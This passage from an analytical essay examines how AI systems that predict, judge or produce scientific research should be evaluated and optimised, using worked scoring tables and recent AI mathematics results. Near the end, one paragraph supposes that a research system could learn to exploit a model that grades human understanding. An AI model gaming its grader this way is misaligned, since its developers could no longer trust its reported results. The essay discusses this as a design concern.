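| Gemini 3.7 Flash's | 60% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's | 54% | 46% |

The two researchers' tastes were similar enough that either one's judgments could substitute for the other's, while the predictor that learned from Claude Haiku 4.5 did little better than chance for one researcher and worse for the other. This result weakens claims that rest on AI judges, though two researchers are a tiny sample and the three AI models were not the strongest available. For example, Tong and colleagues report that Scientific Thinker's ideas beat those of the untrained model in about 80% of comparisons,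 but the judges were three language models, and nobody carried out the ideas.

### Likely discoveries and worthwhile ones

Khosrowi mainly criticizes systems that predict discoveries or recommend research, such as SciMuse and Science4Cast. Their users want to know an idea's pursuitworthiness, meaning how much it deserves to be worked on. Nobody can observe this directly, so developers train the systems on observable signals such as links, citations and ratings, and hope that these correlate with pursuitworthiness.

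Suppose a system predicts that scientists will soon connect a certain material with a certain electrical property. The connection may be likely because existing theory points to it, because a funder has money for it, because the material is fashionable, or because specialists on each side work at well-connected institutes. An accurate system has to take all of these reasons into account, and its prediction does not show which one was decisive.

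Developers therefore make a mistake if they infer that scientists should study something because they probably will. Khosrowi calls this a naturalistic fallacy, the error of inferring that something is good because it happens. Science4Cast's developers described predicting what scientists will work on as a first step towards suggesting topics to them. Some developers instead look for discoveries that scientists would be unlikely to make without help, but a question is not worthwhile just because it has been neglected. For example, no one has measured the gaps between all the grains of sand on a beach, and doing so would not be worthwhile.

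Tong and colleagues partly answer the worry about fame and fashion. They tested Scientific Judge on pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist, and separately on pairs about very similar topics. Training still improved its accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so it must have learned something besides which authors and topics are popular. It could have learned to recognize the quality of ideas, or how easily other researchers can turn an idea into a paper of their own.

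### When scientists follow the predictions

Predictions can also change what they predict. If an economic model forecasts trouble at a bank, customers may withdraw their money and cause the trouble. Khosrowi argues that a system recommending research will have similar effects if it works as intended, because its purpose is to influence what scientists do.

Accuracy, the usual test of systems that predict research, becomes unreliable when the predictions influence what scientists study. Accuracy on old papers is informative because the scientists who wrote them never saw the predictions. But suppose a system lists 20 new combinations of ideas, and scientists would have taken up 6 of them without seeing the list, making it 30% accurate. If grant panels start to favour projects on the list, scientists may take up 16, which raises the accuracy to 80% although the ideas are no better. Scientists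 might instead avoid the list to escape competition, and then a list of excellent ideas would look inaccurate.

Khosrowi pictures all possible discoveries as a landscape, divided into those worth pursuing and those not. One region contains the discoveries people would pursue on their own, and a partly overlapping region contains those they would pursue with AI recommendations. This gives five possible effects.

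| Effect | Pursued without the system? | Pursued with it? | Worth pursuing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Yes | Yes, but sooner | Either |
| Expansion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misdirection | No | Yes | No |
| Foreclosure | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prevention | Yes | No | No |

Expansion and prevention are clearly good, while misdirection and foreclosure are clearly bad. Acceleration is good only to the extent that scientists choose worthwhile projects, since a system can also speed up projects that aren't worth doing. Foreclosure is the hardest to notice, because nobody sees the discovery a scientist would have made with a different project.

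The landscape does not include a way to find the boundary between worthwhile and worthless research. Khosrowi admits this and asks readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that people could agree on one. Hurka and Kitcher would draw it in different places. The landscape does show what evidence developers would need. For example, a funder could give a system's recommendations to a random half of the laboratories that want them, and later ask judges to compare the projects without knowing which laboratories received them. Khosrowi calls for experiments and simulations of this general kind, and argues that without them the case for using such systems remains unproven.

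### Have AI tools narrowed research?

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) is the largest study of how AI affects scientists' choice of topics. It examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total, from their titles and abstracts, and it agreed well with human experts.

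Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues placed papers in a space where those on similar subjects lie close together, and calculated how much of that space a sample of papers spanned. Samples of AI papers spanned 4.63% less than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that scientists crowd around a few popular results without engaging with each other's work.

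They also looked for an explanation and found that funding and a topic's earlier impact had almost nothing to do with where scientists used AI, whereas the amount of available data mattered a great deal. This supports Bisht and colleagues' worry about measurable problems more than Khosrowi's about money and fashion. Hao and colleagues fear that scientists will neglect questions with little data, including some about the origins of natural phenomena.

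However, the study compares papers that used AI with papers that did not, rather than science before AI with science after it. Since fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, science as a whole may have grown broader over the same period. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect, and that they miss any use of AI that authors did not mention. Most of the AI papers used older data-analysis techniques, so the study reveals little about systems that propose ideas.

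*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) reported a more favourable result from over a million papers. It counted a paper as creative if it was both novel and highly cited, and found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to be in the most creative tenth. Scientists who applied existing AI tools mainly combined known ideas in new ways, while those who adapted AI to their own problems more often introduced new concepts. Both studies could be right, since individual papers can be original while the papers as a group crowd into areas with plenty of data. But the creativity measure includes citations, which AI papers attract in large numbers.

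The evidence about systems that suggest ideas is more direct. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences, and the models gave similar answers. They suspect this is partly because training on human preferences rewards answers that raters find familiar. Ding and colleagues also cite research finding that proposals to the US National Institutes of Health written with AI help were more likely to win funding but less distinctive. A system trained on funding decisions could therefore learn to make proposals more alike.

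### The same measures in human hands

Developers can reply that people already choose research similarly. Grant panels look at publication records, reviewers follow fashions, and both overlook work like Mendel's. Tong and colleagues' results suggest that human reviewers and citations often agree. After training on citations alone, Scientific Judge picked the paper with the better review scores in 88.5% of pairs of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, up from 76.8% before training. Someone who distrusts a citation-trained system for following prevailing opinion should have similar doubts about peer review.

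Tong and colleagues also defend citations in principle. They draw on the philosopher David Hume's argument that the joint verdict of qualified judges can set a standard of taste, and they treat citations as such a verdict. But Hume required his judges to be practised, attentive and free of prejudice, and many scientists cite papers they have barely read.

Khosrowi answers that automation applies the same flaws everywhere at once. Suppose three funders each have a 50% chance of rejecting a certain good proposal, independently of the others. The chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If all three rely on the same system, which also rejects such proposals half the time, the chance falls to 50% because the proposal is in effect judged once instead of three times. Real funders share some of their prejudices, so the true difference is probably smaller. Learning each researcher's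 taste separately, as TIGER does, might preserve some variety, though Gu and Krenn warn that a system tuned to one person's interests may keep that person close to familiar topics.

Khosrowi concedes that AI systems have an advantage here, because developers can often correct their flaws in ways that would not work with people. He recommends that developers change what a system predicts and study how its recommendations change. For example, they could train one version on citations and another on experts' interest and see which questions only one of them recommends, a comparison they could not make with a grant panel because it cannot be retrained.

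## What AI research systems should be optimised to produce

Developers have to decide what to reward a research system for, and each view of the value of knowledge suggests a different objective. If knowledge is valuable only for its uses, the system should produce the results with the greatest expected practical benefit. If general truths are worth most, as Hurka thinks, it should establish truths that cover or explain as much as possible. If the value lies in understanding, it should produce general truths that people come to understand. If every truth is valuable in itself, it might produce as many truths as it can.

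### Four invented projects

Suppose a laboratory can give its AI system one of four projects that cost the same. Project A screens chemicals for a new drug. Project B tries to prove a deep theorem, and if it succeeds, Lean will accept the proof but hardly anybody will be able to read it. Project C writes a clear explanation of a theorem that somebody has already proved. Project D proves 10,000 trivial lemmas, such as that 1,003 is odd, and is certain to succeed.

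In the table, use and generality are scored on made-up scales. Grasp is the share of the result, from 0 to 1, that interested people would come to understand.

| Project | Chance of success | Use | Generality | Grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Drug screen | 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 0.9 |
| B. Deep theorem, unreadable proof | 0.5 | 10 | 90 | 0.05 |
| C. Clear explanation | 0.8 | 5 | 40 | 0.8 |
| D. 10,000 trivial lemmas | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

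Expected use is the chance of success times the use, so A scores 0.5 × 100 = 50. Established generality is the chance of success times the generality, whether or not anybody understands the result, so B scores 0.5 × 90 = 45. The generality that people grasp is established generality times grasp, so C scores 0.8 × 40 × 0.8 = 25.6.

| Project | Expected use | Established generality | Generality people grasp | Expected number of truths |
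|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Drug screen | 50 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| B. Deep theorem, unreadable proof | 5 | 45 | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| C. Clear explanation | 4 | 32 | 25.6 | 0.8 |
| D. 10,000 trivial lemmas | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

A different project scores highest under each objective. C gets 32 points for established generality only if the explanation counts as a new truth. Someone who thinks it only restates an old truth would give C zero in that column, and B would win by more.

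Small changes can reverse some of these results. Suppose the theorem in B has a 1% chance of becoming the basis of something like the RSA code, with a use of 10,000 points. That adds 0.5 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 50 to B's expected use, raising it to 55, and B then beats the drug screen. Much of the economic case for pure research depends on guesses like this 1%, which nobody knows how to make.

Measured by the generality that people grasp, B would score higher than C if grasp of its proof rose above about 0.57. The laboratory could do this by running B first and then writing an explanation like C for whatever B proves. If the explanation has the same chance of success and the same clarity as C, the two steps together score at least 0.5 × 0.8 × 90 × 0.8 = 28.8, which is higher than C's score but takes two projects.

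D is harder to exclude than it looks. If each lemma has a generality of 0.005 instead of 0, the 10,000 lemmas together score 50 points, more than the deep theorem. Lynch and Kvanvig think even trivial truths are worth a little, so a system that added up value as they see it might spend all its time on lemmas. Hurka's remedy of discounting further truths of the same kind prevents this. If each lemma is worth half as much as the one before, all 10,000 together are worth less than 0.01 points.

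A single figure for grasp also doesn't distinguish ten specialists who understand everything from a million readers who understand a little. The generality scale assumes that Hurka is right and Kitcher is wrong about what makes a truth significant. No column subtracts for harm, though a system that can screen for medicines can also screen for poisons.

Use and grasp are separate columns, but use often depends on grasp. In *The Mathocalypse*, a blog post about OpenAI's October results, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of them, but he expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find many uses for them, some practical. If he is right, B's 10 for use applies to a theorem that people have understood, and an unreadable proof would be worth less even to someone who cares only about use.

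### When one set of projects serves everyone

If the laboratory has the resources to run A, B and C, it should run all three, and its staff don't need to agree on the reasons. The dispute then affects only D, which hardly anyone would defend. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) argues that the real product of mathematical work is human understanding, and calls theorems and proofs its countable "residue". Even people who disagree with him about the real product rarely want a longer list of theorems for its own sake.

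Computing is now cheap enough that the dispute makes little practical difference for much of pure mathematics. Collas notes that models solve long-open problems for a few thousand dollars. A mathematics department can try a conjecture for the price of a conference trip without deciding what the knowledge is worth, whereas a government considering a new particle collider has to decide, because it would be giving up something else worth billions.

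Hard problems can take far more computing. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours, while most of the company's October results took about three hours each. If an hour costs about the same in both cases, the money spent on computing for this one famous theorem would have paid for nearly 300,000 ordinary attempts. Whether a company should prefer one deep result or many smaller ones depends on which objective in the table it adopts.

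Computing is also a minor cost in projects like A, because a chemist has to make and test whatever the system proposes, and a trial needs patients. Bisht and colleagues contrast research that starts from a need with research that starts from a powerful tool and looks for problems to fit it. They think almost all present uses of AI in science are of the second kind. If they are right, a laboratory can easily end up making and testing candidates that nobody needed.

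### More proofs than people can read

Human attention is scarcer than computing power. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. The papers fully solve 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%. Lean has checked a complete proof for 42%. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

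Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result cost between 100 and 1,000 dollars. Mathematicians thought some of the results were extraordinary. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said of one proof that, if a person had found it, "it would be an instant Fields Medal" (The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026)).

Hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs when Aaronson wrote about them the next day. One of them settles the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper impossible to read without asking an AI model to assemble the key claims from different parts of the text.

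Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), counted at least thirteen problems on the list that he cares a lot about, and expected that checking and digesting their proofs would take months. If a specialist needed one month for each problem, the 372 problems would take 31 years of specialist work, while the successful attempts took about 1,100 hours of computing, or 46 days on a single account. If a company released as many solutions every week, about 1,600 specialists would have to read them full-time.

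The most celebrated result in the release shows what is lost when nobody reads the proofs. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that neither Riemann's zeta function nor a large family of related functions has any zeros with a real part above 7/8. Until then, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region. Leech and colleagues call the result's significance unprecedented but say it has no practical value. Alpöge's November proof of the full hypothesis implies the October result for the zeta function, but not for the related functions.

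If theorems are valued by the generality they establish, the October theorem about the zeta function was therefore worth a great deal for a few weeks and then almost nothing, because the November theorem is stronger. If they are valued by the generality that people grasp, the ranking may be reversed, because a specialist can read the 199 pages of the October proof but nobody can read the 17 million lines of Lean in the November one. Until somebody digests the later proof, the weaker theorem may give people a better idea of why the primes are as regular as they are.

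Unread results can also make it less likely that anyone will explain them. Bessis describes announcing what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk, shortly after leaving academia. He hoped that a young mathematician would one day work it out properly. He now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone else's reason to write it up. If he is right, running B can reduce the number of people willing to do C, so the two projects compete even when computing costs nothing.

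OpenAI seems to have accepted part of this criticism. When it published three more discoveries on 26 October, it described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results. This is sensible, but it still takes up the experts' scarce time, and a company's release schedule determines what they work on.

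How scarce attention is depends on what one values. Someone who wants only established truths needs hardly any of it, because Lean does the checking and people need to confirm only that each statement means what they think it means. Someone who wants practical applications needs people's attention for as long as people do the applying. Aaronson notes that one could leave AI models to understand and apply the ideas, and if that works, attention stops being a limit for this purpose too. Someone who values human understanding still needs people to do the reading, though AI can help them get more from each hour of it, as it did for Moshkovitz.

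### Who chooses the questions

The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the October results, saying in a statement that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson calls this position untenable. He argues that anyone may try open problems, and that leaving them alone would serve mathematicians' careers rather than the public. Srinivasa Ramanujan, a self-taught Indian mathematician, wrote to Hardy with pages of strange formulas, and Aaronson imagines Hardy replying by asking who had requested them.

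Aaronson is right that a result can be valuable even if nobody asked for it. But Hardy and his colleague J. E. Littlewood spent only an evening on Ramanujan's first letter. When results take years to read, whoever chooses the questions is also deciding how other people spend their time.

Khosrowi thinks who should set the research agenda depends on what science is for. If science aims at truth or knowledge as such, and machines are better than people at finding efficient routes to it, perhaps machines should set as much of the agenda as they can. If it aims at truths that matter to people, as Kitcher holds, and people discover what matters to them partly by doing science, people must stay heavily involved.

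The claim about truth as such needs an extra step. A machine that seeks truth as such still has to rank some truths above others, or it may as well choose D, and somebody has to supply that ranking. If Hurka is right that generality makes truths worth knowing, a machine might be better than people at judging which truths those are, and Khosrowi's conclusion follows. If truth has no such internal ranking, there is nothing for the machine to judge better than people do.

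The claim about truths that matter to people also needs support. Kitcher's ideal of well-ordered science leaves open who makes the decisions, so a machine that accurately predicted the outcome of his imaginary public debate could set a well-ordered agenda. Khosrowi mentions a stricter view, on which a discovery becomes significant only because people played the right part in deciding that it is. On that view, a machine cannot set the agenda even if it predicts perfectly, just as nobody can cast another person's vote by guessing it. Khosrowi does not commit himself to this view. It seems right about political decisions, such as how much public money to spend, but much less plausible about theorems. If a machine picked a theorem that mathematicians then loved, it would be odd to say that the theorem did not matter because they had not chosen it.

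Khosrowi gives four reasons to doubt that it would work as a compromise to have people choose the values and machines figure out how to serve them.

People often do not know what they value until the research is under way. Few people worried about whether algorithms were fair to people until machine learning produced unfair ones, and that worry then changed what researchers studied. This is his most serious objection, but it is an objection to fixing the values once, not to the division itself. A laboratory could review the system's findings every few months and revise its instructions. Bisht and colleagues similarly recommend that an AI scientist keep a lasting record of its beliefs and of objectives that shift during an investigation.

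Khosrowi also notes that people cannot easily tell whether a system is serving their values, since funding and fashion influence its recommendations too. He doubts that any institution could enforce the division, because a scientist in a hurry to publish will be tempted simply to follow a recommendation. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (November 2026) studied more than 1,800 scientists who use ChatGPT and found that 68% had used it to develop research ideas. These are the company's own customers, so the share among all scientists is probably lower. The report also describes them as staying involved after they delegate a task, though they may not reconsider why the task is worth doing.

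His remaining objection is that present systems give people no way to state their values and get recommendations that depend on them. This is already partly out of date. He acknowledges that Google's Co-Scientist accepts a detailed description of a problem, and TIGER learns individual researchers' preferences. But he worries that values nobody chose can enter during Co-Scientist's long internal debates, where users cannot see them.

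In practice, people still choose most of the questions. The astrophysicist Adam Frank stresses in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026) that people gave the models both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an earlier set of ten results as solving problems of substantial interest to the mathematicians in each field. But this is changing. To judge the importance of the October results, Leech and colleagues used a list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, ranked by AI systems.

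### Wolfram on choosing mathematics

Stephen Wolfram, who created the program Mathematica, thinks choosing questions is the part of mathematics that people will keep. In *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?* (2026), he argues that questions define great mathematics more than anything else, and that human imagination guides them. He recalls that when Mathematica appeared in 1988, some people also expected it to make mathematics pointless. It took over working out integrals, and mathematicians went on to harder things.

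Besides pointing to what machines are bad at, Wolfram doubts that mathematicians are filling in an inevitable "book of right answers". He has long studied the space of all possible mathematical systems, most of which nobody has ever looked at. If there are endlessly many true theorems about endlessly many systems, a machine needs some criterion besides truth to decide where to look. Existing mathematics covers only a small region that people found interesting. This argument about theorems is the same one Kitcher makes about maps.

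Some of Wolfram's own work points the other way. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he listed the theorems of elementary logic from the simplest upwards. The theorems that textbooks name were almost exactly those that don't follow from earlier ones in the list. A mechanical rule thus picked out nearly the same theorems as human taste, which is what Hurka would expect if significance belongs to the truths themselves. But logic is a small, tidy subject, and nobody has shown that such a rule works for geometry or number theory.

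The October results also count against drawing the line at imagination. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick was to replace a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. He told Proofs and Prompts that the trick turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Making that connection looks like the kind of imagination Wolfram has in mind. Sauer concluded that mathematicians should not fall back on whatever qualities they currently regard as human, because that set will keep shrinking.

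Terence Tao defends the human role for a different reason. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that he expects a shortage of proofs to give way to an overload. Mathematicians would then have to decide which results matter, how to present them and what research should aim for. This argument does not assume that machines lack imagination, because it rests on people having the best claim to decide how to use their own limited attention.

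That claim is strong for explanations that mathematicians are meant to read. It is weak for theorems that nobody will read, because these do mathematicians no harm unless, as Bessis fears, announcing a result discourages further work. So machines could reasonably choose many of their own targets in projects like B, while people choose which results deserve a project like C.

### Mixing the objectives

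A developer who is unsure which view is right might reward a system for what each view values. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that only use matters, a 25% chance that the value lies in established generality, and a 25% chance that it lies in the generality people grasp, she could weight the columns of the table by these probabilities and add them up.

To do this she needs a common scale, and the columns do not share one. If she adds the raw numbers and gives counting truths a weight of only 1%, D gets 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 points, more than any other project can score. The view with the biggest numbers therefore decides the ranking, even if she thinks it is very unlikely.

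She can avoid this by dividing each column by its highest score, so that the best project on each view gets 1. With weights of 50%, 25% and 25%, A then scores 0.54, C 0.47 and B 0.32. But the result now depends on which projects are on the list. If somebody adds a fifth project with an expected use of 500 and no generality, A's score for use falls from 1 to 0.1 and its total falls to 0.09. That puts A behind C, at 0.43, and B, at 0.28, even though nothing about the three projects has changed. If the fifth project then turns out to be impossible, the developer has to put A back on top.

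A weighted sum has another weakness that matters more in training. It rewards a system for producing only one kind of result. Suppose an hour of computing can earn either ten points for checked theorems or two points for better explanations, and each kind has a weight of 50%. An hour on theorems then scores 5 and an hour on explanations scores 1, so the system scores highest by spending every hour on theorems. If the developer raises the weight on explanations to 80%, theorems still score higher, by 2 to 1.6. At 85%, explanations score higher, by 1.7 to 1.5, and the system does best by abandoning theorems. No weight makes the system keep producing both unless the points for one kind shrink as it produces more of that kind.

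When an AI research system is optimised for several goals, the ones its developer can measure will usually get most of the effort. Lean can score every proof, but nobody knows how well people have grasped an explanation until they have studied it. The developer will have to estimate their understanding with another model, which the system may learn to exploit. Bisht and colleagues describe the choice of problems as a judgment that combines theoretical importance, feasibility, the needs of the field and people's need to understand, in ways that "resist formal specification". Goals that can't be specified will remain mainly in the description of the system and have little effect on what it produces.

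The October papers look like the work of such a system. They include many proofs that Lean accepts, but the write-ups, as Wilton noticed, vary wildly in quality. This is only a guess, because OpenAI has not said how it trained the model. Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the company had disclosed neither its procedure nor the model's design.

### Separate budgets

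A better way to handle the uncertainty is to divide resources among the goals instead of combining them into one score. A laboratory could reserve part of its computing for useful results, part for deep theorems and part for explanations, and train or instruct a system separately for each. Nobody then has to measure a drug's usefulness and a theorem's generality on the same scale, and an easily measured objective can't take computing time from the others. The shares still reflect a judgment about value, but the laboratory can state it openly and revise it, as governments do when they fund a health institute and an arts council from the same taxes.

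Attention should be budgeted separately, and most of it should go to explanation. Almost all the arguments for the final value of knowledge support understanding more strongly than establishing truths, and for now later uses also usually depend on understanding. Mathematicians already promise understanding to the public. An essay in Boston Review reports that nine out of ten of one department's proposals to the National Science Foundation in a single year used the word "understand" in the abstract. A system for pure research should therefore aim mainly at general truths that people come to grasp. It can still pursue proofs, because it needs something to explain.

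This objective has its own bias towards whatever is easy to explain. Some short theorems have no proof that a person could read, and a system rewarded for human understanding would never look for such proofs. That is a reason to reserve some computing for projects like B, especially for statements on which many other results depend. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis was worth having even in its present form.

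Developers can occasionally test directly how well readers understand a machine's explanation. They could give one group the explanation and another the original proof, then ask both groups questions that neither text answers outright. If each test took twenty readers ten hours each, it would use 200 hours of expert time. Nobody could do that for thousands of explanations, but a laboratory could test a random few each month and check whether the scores from the model that grades the rest match the readers' results. Where they differ, the laboratory should rely on the readers' results.

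People who value knowledge only for its uses have a fair objection to setting aside money for human understanding. If machines come to apply ideas as well as they prove theorems, better medicines and cheaper energy will no longer justify that spending. Funders who share this view should then cut the budget, while those who think understanding is good in itself should not. Until then, both can support most of the same projects.
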